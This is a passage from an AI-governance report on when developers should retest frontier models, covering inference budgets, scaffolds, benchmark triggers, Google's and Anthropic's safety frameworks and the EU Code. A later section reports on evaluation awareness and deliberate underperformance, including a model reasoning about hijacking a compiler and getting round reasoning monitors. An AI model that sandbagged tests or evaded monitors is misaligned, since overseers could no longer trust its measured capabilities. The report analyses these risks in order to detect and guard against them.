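At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points under the Standard harness but made almost no difference under the other harness. Higher effort did not mean higher spending, probably because more careful reasoning about each move reduces the number of moves needed.

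OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in settings that raise its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

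A better harness can raise a model's capability while reducing token use. Across games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the better one used 49% fewer tokens. A trigger based on tokens or spending would miss this kind of improvement, so a developer's evaluation schedule needs a separate trigger for harness changes.

Additions to a scaffold don't always improve results. Adamczewski and Bloom equipped their agent with helper agents, a persistent memory and an offline library of mathematics papers, although neither the more elaborate agent nor the library had improved results on another set of open conjectures. In its hacking tests, AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. McFadyen and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by using one plain scaffold on their five main tests and changing only the budget and the rules for submitting answers.

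A developer that plans to change both the scaffold and the token limit can separate the effects by running a small set of tasks under all four combinations of old and new settings. If the score improves only when the new scaffold and the higher limit are used together, testing each change alone would have missed the gain.

### Tokens, dollars and hours

A token limit is easy to enforce and to check in the logs, but the developer must state which tokens count. An agent that re-reads a 100,000-token history at each of 100 steps has processed 10 million tokens, though it may have written only 100,000. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses a budget of 100 million tokens that includes re-read text held in a cache. The same budget would allow far more work if it counted only new text.

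Some models also achieve more than others with the same number of tokens. In tests of electronic circuit layout, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports an average score of 0.75 for GPT-6 Astra with 11.2 million tokens per task, against 0.48 for the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with 34.5 million. An unchanged token limit therefore allows more capable work when a developer replaces a model with a more efficient one.

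Hours are the natural unit for someone supervising an agent, and a longer time limit can greatly improve an agent's results. The agents in *AutoDataBench* (2026) write training tasks for other models. When the time limit rose from 45 minutes to three hours, the score of one model, kimi-k3, rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent needed the extra time to try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty. But the same limit in hours allows far more work if the chips are faster or many agents run in parallel.

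A dollar limit comes closest to the constraint on someone who wants to misuse a model, because that person has a limited amount of money to spend. But prices change, and Epoch's accidental overspending shows that a wrong price can nearly double a budget.

The price of a given level of capability can fall while developers charge more for their best model. In 2025, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cited an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference had fallen by 90% over 18 months, and wrote that the cost per task was falling too. But new models often cost more per token. Astra costs about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Mythos costs five times as much as Opus 4.6.

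The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. If a new model costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens, the task becomes a third cheaper. A developer that tracks only the price per token would wrongly conclude that misuse had become more expensive.

Falling costs matter most for tasks at which a model rarely succeeds. Suppose one attempt at a hacking task costs $10, about the average AISI paid per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and succeeds 0.1% of the time. A person with $1,000 can make 100 attempts and has about a 10% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If the cost falls by 90%, with no change to the model or the limits on its use, the same money buys 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to 63%.

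### Writing an inference trigger

No published framework appears to set a numerical trigger for inference compute. The EU Code lists inference compute as a possible condition but gives no figure, and the multiples that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI once published applied to training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the AI Act's compute threshold, a revoked US executive order and an emerging British code, and found that none of them covers inference.

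Some developers report how much inference they allow in their tests. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reporting on recent models. Anthropic gave results for five attempts per question in one biology test, and OpenAI for 12 attempts in hacking challenges. For tests of AI research, Google DeepMind mentioned 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, and each set totals about 32 hours. The comparison records no such figures for the other five companies. These figures describe how companies run their tests, whereas a trigger would have to specify when they test again.

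A signatory of the Code could, for example, commit to running a light test:

- before the token limit for one task, counting helper agents and re-read text, reaches ten times the limit at the last test;
- before anyone outside the research team can use a new reasoning mode, or a scaffold that changes how the model stores or summarises its earlier work;
- when $1,000 buys twice as many attempts at the test tasks as it did at the last test.

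The factor of ten has some basis. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that multiplying inference compute by ten can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by three to ten. That would make a tenfold step in inference roughly comparable to the fourfold and sixfold steps that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used for training. The estimate dates from 2023, and the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. For hacking, where AISI still finds large gains at high levels of inference compute, a smaller step might be safer.

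The price trigger counts attempts because the cost of an attempt depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model needs. If costs continued to fall by 90% every 18 months, they would halve about every five and a half months, so this trigger would require roughly two tests a year. A developer knows its planned price cuts and can test before they take effect.

A user can also get around a per-task token limit by saving the model's work and continuing in a new session. A developer should therefore test with more tokens than it allows per task, and it could set a separate trigger for the total number of tokens one account may use. Results from tests well above the current limit also remain useful when the limit later rises.

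One long run is enough to estimate performance at several budgets. If the tester records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, a run with a limit of 50 million also gives the result for 10 million or 25 million. The estimate is imperfect because a model that knows its budget may pace itself differently. McFadyen and colleagues use the last part of such a curve to judge whether more computation would still help:

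gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

If a model solves 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, its score is rising by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 divided by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2). McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as weak growth. All ten models in their main set of hacking tasks were above that level at 50 million tokens. A developer that gets such a result knows its test has not reached the model's ceiling, and should be slow to raise the limit.

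Tests of this kind are affordable. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 20 hacking tasks would cost around $1,000. Each attempt may be slow, but the developer could run them in parallel overnight. Bowley, citing AISI's research, reports that the best run by Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens took around ten hours and cost about $80.

### Counting inference in governance

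Ord argues that rules based on training compute will become less useful if developers rely more on inference, since a model below the threshold could match one above it by running longer on each task. Ansari proposes governing inference itself and lists 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring how people run models, verifying what they run and enforcing limits. He judges that 15 of them could draw on technology that large commercial providers already use. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five.

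The technology depends on cooperation from whoever runs the model. Ansari rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that wants to evade them. Even when companies cooperate, inference is harder to supervise than training. A cloud provider can identify the few customers that rent thousands of chips for months, but inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. Monitoring each request also intrudes much further on users' privacy.

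These proposals are weakest for models with published weights, because a developer's limits on tokens, attempts and reasoning time apply only to its own service. Ord points out that if good performance requires 100 times as much computation per task, running an open model for millions of tasks becomes very expensive, which makes the model less useful and less worrying. But Ord adds that someone who needs only a few successes, for example to get information for making a biological weapon, can still pay for them.

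For such a model, the developer should test with a budget that a well-funded misuser could afford, and estimate how the score would rise with 10 or 100 times as much compute to allow for later price falls. A price trigger reached after publication can only serve to warn the public and other developers.

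## Triggers set by measured capability, and when a light test must lead to a full one

Compute, training stages, access and token limits are proxies for a model's capability. Measured capability would be a more direct trigger, but the developer would have to test the model to find out whether an evaluation is due.

Developers can avoid this circular problem by starting with a test that takes so little effort that they can run it without first deciding whether it is needed. General benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in subjects such as coding, science and reasoning, come close, because developers already run them to compare their models with competitors' models. A developer can run them at a fixed point, such as the end of each post-training phase, and follow up a large change in the scores with a short test for a particular danger. The result of the short test then helps the developer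 decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

### How Google moves from light tests to full ones

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. The framework centres on critical capability levels, the minimum abilities with which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google added no safeguards. There are levels for hacking, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google defines them in words. A model reaches the hacking level, for example, when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The procedure for finding out whether a model is near such a level works as follows:

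1. Google carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Later checkpoints count as versions of the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.
2. When a post-training run ends, Google compares checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. It considers the new version's origin and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks.
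3. Google may then run light versions of its "early warning evaluations", the tests it has designed for specific dangers, to confirm that the model is still below the critical levels.
4. Google carries out another full assessment before releasing the version if two conditions hold. The version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.
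5. In a full assessment, Google runs the complete early warning evaluations, with scaffolds and inference compute suited to the threat. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below each critical level.
6. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which will usually add safeguards. If Google finds the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead change the alert threshold.

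The procedure avoids the circularity described above because its trigger is a development stage, the end of a post-training run. Like Anthropic's former fourfold rule, it measures change from the last fully assessed version. It also detects post-training gains that Google's former sixfold compute rule could have missed.

Almost every step depends on Google's judgement. The framework gives no figures for "meaningful" or "material", and the second condition in step 4 depends on what Google believes. That condition has a sensible purpose, since a model that has only become better at translation doesn't need another weapons assessment. But the light danger tests in step 3, which could best inform Google's belief, are optional. Google could look at general benchmarks, conclude that its earlier reasoning still holds, and never test for the danger itself. Making step 3 compulsory would probably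 improve the procedure more than any other single change, and it would take little extra work.

Letting a company move an alert threshold after a model has reached it is also risky. Google may have set its threshold too low, in which case correcting it is reasonable, but a company that wants to release a model has a motive to decide that the threshold was too low. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review from the research organisation GovAI, praises the clearer process but criticises the reliance on internal judgement. Google involves outside experts "as needed" without stating when, and the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens if internal teams disagree.

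#### Exempt deployments

Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Its governance body must first decide, based on a safety case, that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level.

Internal use is a larger gap, because the full assessment is due before the first release outside the company, so employees can work with a new model that hasn't had one. Google promises periodic risk assessments, which also cover high-risk internal uses, once a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. But someone has to test the model to learn that it has reached this point. The change checks at the end of post-training could do this if they always included a short test of these two skills.

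That point is one of two "tracked capability levels" that Google added in version 3.1; the other concerns CBRN weapons. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) presents them as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner. Reaching an alert threshold means that a critical level may be near, whereas reaching a tracked level means that the risk may itself need safeguards. The GovAI review objects that the tracked and critical CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that it is unclear which tests would show that a model can evade oversight. Until Google clarifies this, it will be hard to set a pass mark for a light test.

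### Three Gemini models in 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, reports a full assessment under the previous version of the framework. The model reached the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had, so Google DeepMind tested it further and concluded that it was still below the critical level. The model stayed below the alert thresholds in the other areas. When a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind infers that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This inference is safe only if the threshold is low enough.

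In May, Google DeepMind took the shorter route for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares the new model with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 benchmark measures. The new model did better on ten, including tests of financial analysis (57.9% against 43.0%) and coding in a command-line terminal (76.2% against 70.3%), and worse on two reasoning tests and one test with long texts. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety", and relied on the February assessment. It did extra tests only for hacking, because earlier models had reached the alert threshold there, and found the model below the critical level.

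The decision is defensible. Better financial analysis is weak evidence of weapons-related skills, and Google DeepMind tested the danger most closely related to the model's gains. However, better coding agents also matter for automating AI research, and the card mentions no additional testing in that area. It also gives no scores from the safety tests, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. A company that takes this approach should at least list the dangerous skills relevant to each improved benchmark and explain why it did or didn't test them.

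By October, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for hacking and for biological information, or the tracked level for evading oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes this statement from the company's safety report. Eight months earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below even the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The change shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated, but it doesn't show that the February inference failed, because approaching a level isn't the same as reaching it.

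Mowshowitz notes that the report runs to 217 pages, compared with the few sentences on frontier safety in the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. He also sees developers moving towards holistic assessment, in which they run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. Fixed rules for escalation partly protect against the second case, because a company that breaks them has to do so visibly.

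### Benchmark triggers at other companies

METR compared the safety policies of 12 developers in December 2025. It found that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies, unlike most of the others. A fixed score makes the rule easy to check, but it is a reliable trigger only if testers try hard to get the model's best score. Neither company is among the seven whose policies METR lists as covering this effort, known as elicitation.

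Magic also committed to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, with advice from experts, before it deploys frontier coding models. Microsoft relies less on scores for its final judgement. According to METR's excerpts, it uses a "deeper capability assessment" to place a model at low, medium, high or critical risk, and prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while methods are still developing. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that thresholds for hacking can be hard to set and evaluate, even though every member company has named hacking as a key risk.

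METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the best, has a more explicit two-stage rule. A developer may treat its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

- the model scores below a set limit on every general benchmark in a list, which might cover factual knowledge, mathematics and programming;
- it also scores below a set limit on every cheap test related to weapons, hacking or AI research;
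- the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these conditions fails, the developer must begin more intensive evaluations. The third condition is useful because extra training on biological data could make a model dangerous in one field without raising its general scores. METR also asks developers to estimate from smaller models how much training compute would take a model past the limits, so that a high score doesn't come as a surprise. METR leaves the limits blank in the template, suggests setting them cautiously, and acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky capabilities.

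Once a developer's best model has passed a fixed limit of this kind, every stronger model will pass it too, so the score no longer helps decide when the next assessment is due. METR's template then calls for another assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every six months. A frontier company that wants to keep using capability as a trigger needs a relative rule, such as a set gain in points since the last full assessment.

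### When general benchmarks fail as a filter

A relative rule depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Google DeepMind reported these scores when it replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1% | 77.1% | +46.0 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 59.2% | 85.9% | +26.7 |
| APEX-Agents (long professional tasks) | 18.4% | 33.5% | +15.1 |
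| GPQA Diamond (scientific knowledge) | 91.9% | 94.3% | +2.4 |
| τ2-bench Telecom (tool use in customer service) | 98.0% | 99.3% | +1.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (understanding images and text) | 81.0% | 80.5% | −0.5 |

A developer that required a new assessment after a ten-point gain would have had to run one after any of the first three results, but not after any of the last three. On the telecom test, the gain couldn't have exceeded two points however much the model had improved. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to separate them. Three competing models in the same comparison scored between 97.9% and 99.3% on it.

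Counting errors instead of successes recovers some of the lost information. The telecom error rate fell by about two thirds, from 2.0% to 0.7%. But in a test of 100 tasks, this would be a difference of about one task, which could easily be chance. It is better to replace a benchmark before it saturates and to test the last fully assessed model on the replacement, so that the developer still has a baseline.

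Broken tasks can put the highest achievable score well below 100%. If a tenth of the tasks in a test reject correct solutions because their answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score 90% and never reach an alert threshold of 92%. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks would score only 72%. Developers can find many of these faults by having a person read the tasks that every strong model fails. Answer keys that count wrong answers as correct raise scores instead, as do questions that have leaked into the training data.

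#### Dangerous skills that move separately

Even a benchmark without such faults may miss a dangerous change if the dangerous skill doesn't improve along with general ability. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro gave five results that no single number could have described. Hacking ability increased, and the score for machine-learning research rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a scale normalised to human performance. The highest measured effect on people's beliefs stayed at an odds ratio of 3.6 relative to a baseline without AI. Performance in stealth tests was similar, but the newer model understood its own situation better.

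Google DeepMind also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which gives it more computation for reasoning. In hacking tests, this mode did considerably worse once the evaluators accounted for its cost, and it showed no higher capability even with a lot of inference compute. AISI, by contrast, found large gains in its hacking tests when it raised token limits. The two findings are compatible because Deep Think and a longer agent session use extra computation differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a mode that helps with science questions will help equally with hacking.

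Separate measurement seems to matter most for hacking at present. It was the only area in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold, and the one in which OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. An average of general benchmarks can easily hide a rise in hacking ability. If an index weights ten tests equally, and the hacking score rises by 30 points while the other nine rise by one point each, the index rises by only 3.9 points. That would not trigger a rule that requires a new assessment after a five-point rise.

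General benchmarks are therefore a reasonable way to notice that a model has changed, but they are poor evidence that a particular danger has stayed the same. The fix is to also run at least one short test for each danger, whatever the general scores.

### How often light tests are wrong

Suppose a light test detects 80% of the models that have a dangerous skill and misses the other 20%. If a developer runs three different tests with this detection rate, and their errors are independent, all three miss a dangerous model in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. But if the tests all fail for the same reason, the second and third add nothing and the developer still misses 20%.

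Real tests will usually fall between these extremes. The middle column of the table shows the results if 10% of dangerous models escape every light test for some shared reason, and each test independently detects eight out of nine of the rest. One test then still detects 80% of all dangerous models.

| Number of tests | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 10% escape every test | Missed if all errors are shared |
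|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle case, almost all the benefit comes from the second test, and no number of further tests can bring the miss rate below 10%. The developer would gain more by removing the shared cause, for example by improving the scaffold, than by adding tests that it also affects.

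False alarms also add up. If a test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, a developer that runs it monthly has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of at least one false alarm in a year. Google DeepMind has seen this problem in its automated content-safety tests, which look for everyday policy violations rather than dangerous skills. When staff reviewed the losses those tests had recorded for Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found the overwhelming majority were either false positives or not egregious.

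A developer should follow an alarm from a light test with a stronger test, one more likely to detect the skill if it is present, and not let a second light test cancel the alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, acting only when a second light test confirms the first cuts the chance of a false alarm in 12 rounds to about 3%. But it also cuts detection from 80% to 64%, because both tests have to detect the skill.

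#### What a clean result is worth

The chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean result depends on how likely the danger was beforehand. If 5 of 100 model versions have a dangerous skill, a test with the error rates above would catch four of them and wrongly flag about five of the 95 harmless versions, so slightly fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. Of the roughly 91 versions that passed, one, or 1.1%, would be dangerous.

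If models then improved so that 50 of 100 versions had the skill, the same test would miss ten of them and pass about 47 harmless versions, so 17% of the versions with a clean result would be dangerous. A clean result would be far less reassuring than before. This is a good reason to stop relying on light tests for a danger once a model has reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's additional hacking tests on each of the two later models fit this reasoning.

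Random variation in the score is easier to handle. If a model can solve 40% of a large pool of tasks, its score on 200 tasks drawn from the pool will have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and it will score below 34% about one time in 20. A developer that wants to catch models at 40% should therefore set the trigger for closer testing at 34%, but a model with a true rate of 30% would also reach that trigger about 11% of the time.

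### Why several tests can fail together

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary reason for several tests to understate a model's capability at once. If a developer runs three hacking tests with a scaffold that loses track of the model's earlier work, all three will understate what the model can do. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers records no elicitation methods for five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), though those five may have done more than they published. Anthropic reported that it adjusted its prompts after analysing failures, and that it tested model versions without refusals. OpenAI also used such versions, along with special scaffolds and prompts, but didn't specify in which tests.

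A light test uses weaker elicitation than a full one, and a developer can measure how much this lowers the score. If a model in the last full assessment scored 25% on a hacking test with plain prompts and 40% with the best available methods, the next model's light score probably also understates its ability by at least 15 percentage points. This estimate will go out of date when scaffolds improve, so the developer should measure the gap again at every full assessment.

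A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a less familiar and potentially worse problem. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, requires a model to work out facts about its own situation, and models are getting better at this. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including one about how often it was overseen. It stayed below the alert threshold because its results on other challenges were inconsistent.

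Mowshowitz writes that evaluation awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, although the evidence is mixed on how much it affects the results. In reasoning he quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The model was apparently considering how others would see it, so a tester who saw only its good behaviour might have misjudged what it would do unobserved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of CBRN risks.

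A model that recognises a capability test will still show its real ability unless it deliberately does worse. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable, because a model can give a misleading impression merely by being careful when it suspects a test. The bias can also go the other way, as it may have done with the newer models in Anthropic's simulations.

Short automated tests are probably easier to recognise than real work, since few users send 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety. Three such tests could therefore share the same weakness. The developer can look for deliberate underperformance in several ways:

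- It can read the model's written reasoning during the test. Argon can often get round monitors that do this when it has a reason to, according to Mowshowitz, but its performance on hard tasks suffers.
- It can fine-tune a copy briefly on correct answers to similar tasks. If the score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the skill already.
- It can compare test results with ordinary use. A model that repairs difficult security flaws for staff but fails easy exercises in a hacking test deserves a closer look.

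The third check is cheap during internal deployment and doesn't depend on the model's mistaking a test for real work.

### Do light tests predict the results of full ones?

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. The most realistic test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon is a human-uplift trial, in which one group works on a task with the model and another works without it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group used only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

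With groups this small, even such a trial gives an uncertain result. Suppose two of ten people succeed without the model and five of ten succeed with it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 17% of the time. Grading plans on a scale, as Deloitte did, gives more information than counting successes. But one small trial can't establish which score on a quick test corresponds to dangerous help, and researchers are still working on the method. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) proposed one approach to judging such results in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

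Indirect evidence suggests that short biology tests flag models early, before they can give an attacker sufficient help. METR's template lists reference scores for two tests on laboratory protocols. On one, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1% and a human expert 79%. On the other, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and the average expert 38.4%. Yet Google DeepMind judged the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its CBRN alert threshold. It found that the model could give highly accurate and actionable information but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages. Short tests score answers to single questions, so they don't measure whether a model can help an attacker complete every critical stage.

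The comparison is loose, because the models and companies differ and Google DeepMind's verdict involved judgement. If it holds, a high score on a short biology test is weak evidence of real danger, but still a good reason to investigate further. It would also mean developers can't use human expert performance as a universal alert threshold. In hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, a short test is more like the real task and probably predicts better.

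Developers could produce better evidence by recording the light-test results that preceded each full assessment. They would still have few cases for years. If light tests had flagged all of the first five models in which a full assessment found a dangerous skill, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. A developer can add cases by training copies of a model to conceal a skill it is known to have, then counting how many copies the light tests catch.

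### A rule for escalation

Because the Code sets no score for escalation, a signatory needs a rule of its own, with two scores for each danger, fixed before the test. METR's template asks developers to publish something similar: a score below which they are confident that the model lacks the capability, and a best estimate of how a model that had it would score. With those two numbers, a developer could proceed as follows:

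1. At every trigger point, run the general benchmarks and one short test for each danger. If all danger scores are below the lower line and there is no other reason for concern, record the results and continue.
2. If a score falls between the two lines, run a stronger test for that danger within a week. Use a different type of task, a version of the model without refusals, better tools and more inference compute. Hold back any wider access until the result is in.
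3. Start a full assessment of that danger if the stronger test can't rule out the capability, or if the first score was already above the upper line. Extend it to other dangers if the same improvement could affect them.
4. Go directly to a full assessment if there are signs of deliberate underperformance, if the model has been involved in a serious unexplained incident, or if a test is so close to saturation that it can no longer give a warning.
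5. Let someone outside the team that built the model approve any decision not to escalate, and any change to the two scores, with written reasons.

Suppose the thresholds for a hacking test are 34% and 45%, and a new version of a model scores 37%. The developer gives a copy of that version ten times as many tokens and a better scaffold, tests it on a different set of attacks, and finds that it completes several that require skills close to the critical level. The developer then begins a full assessment of hacking, but doesn't repeat its biology assessment if the biology score is low and the reasoning behind the earlier result still holds.

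Step 3 uses "can't rule out" as its standard because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of an early test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used this standard in 2026 for their most capable models. It will lead to some full assessments that find nothing, but the stronger test in step 2 should keep their number manageable.

Developers should also occasionally choose a version at random from those that passed every light test, and assess it fully. Otherwise they would closely examine only the models that the light tests had flagged, and would have no way to learn how many dangerous ones the tests had missed.

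## Elapsed time and events after release

Developers usually do not change a model version's parameters after release, but pre-release test results can still become misleading because users, safeguards and tests keep changing.

Users build better scaffolds and find better prompts. The gains can be sudden, as when changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If testers finish before anyone has thought of such a change, they measure less capability than users will eventually get.

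Safeguards weaken because many people look for ways around them, known as jailbreaks. Suppose a particular jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find, on average. Twenty testers working full time for four weeks spend 3,200 hours and have about a 27% chance of finding it. After release, 5,000 users who each spend an hour a week searching have a 63% chance of finding it within two weeks and about a 99% chance within nine. Once one of them publishes it, everyone else can use it without searching.

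A developer can automate part of this search. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks. Anthropic compared it with the bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, that it ran on its biological-weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026. By Anthropic's own assessment, the system met its goal of matching or exceeding the outsiders' combined findings. Even a system that came close to this standard could retest the filters every week.

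Tests also improve as researchers write harder tasks and learn better elicitation, so a new test can reveal a skill that an older one missed in the same model. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found that some of its tests had not let the model reason step by step or make several attempts, which could have lowered the scores.

A calendar trigger suits gradual changes like these because nobody has to notice them first, but the interval has to fit the pace of change. The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, was planned as an annual review for policymakers, but an update came out early because a yearly report could not keep up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year.

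### Monitoring and reassessment under the Code

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to keep gathering information about a model's capabilities, behaviour, affordances and effects after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, incident forms, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of the model's use. Signatories that build their own products on the model must monitor it there too. Signatories use the findings to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether they must update the Model Report, the document that justifies the release to the AI Office.

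Signatories also have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model are exempt. A company normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The public may therefore learn of a flaw six weeks after the company does, so a trigger based on outside findings should start on the day the company receives them.

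Measure 7.6 governs updates to the Model Report. A signatory must update it when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives these examples:

- a condition that the company itself named in the report as one that would invalidate its reasoning has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute;
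- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, or test methods have improved materially.

The first example allows a company to write its own event triggers before release. Measure 7.2 requires the company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If the justification assumes that nobody has found a general way past the filters, the publication of such a jailbreak is a trigger the company has already agreed to.

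Before a company offers a deliberately changed model on the market, it must finish the update and the full assessment behind it. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The Code doesn't limit how long a company may remain unaware, which is a good reason to run light tests at regular intervals.

For a company's most capable models on the market, the updated report is due at least every six months, even if nothing seems to have happened. It requires a new full assessment. The six-month rule has three exceptions:

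- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

A new scaffold can change what a model can do even when its parameters are fixed, so a company needs evidence that the model's capabilities have not changed before it claims the exception for unchanged models. Rerunning the light tests with the best current scaffold would provide some of that evidence.

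The exception for an imminent successor depends on a release plan, which can change. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had relied on the exception, but a company that had would have been left with an old report on a model that would stay in use longer than planned.

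### Anthropic's calendar for Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, combines a calendar with exceptions for unusually capable or risky models. Anthropic commits to publishing:

- a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports;
- a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
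- a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those of all the models it has publicly analysed.

This is a schedule for reports. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy doesn't say when Anthropic has to run the evaluations. Some checks happen at other times, such as the review process before internal deployment listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. As a signatory of the EU Code, Anthropic also has to define trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations, which this policy doesn't do.

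The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model, and the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. All three could finish training between two Risk Reports published six months apart.

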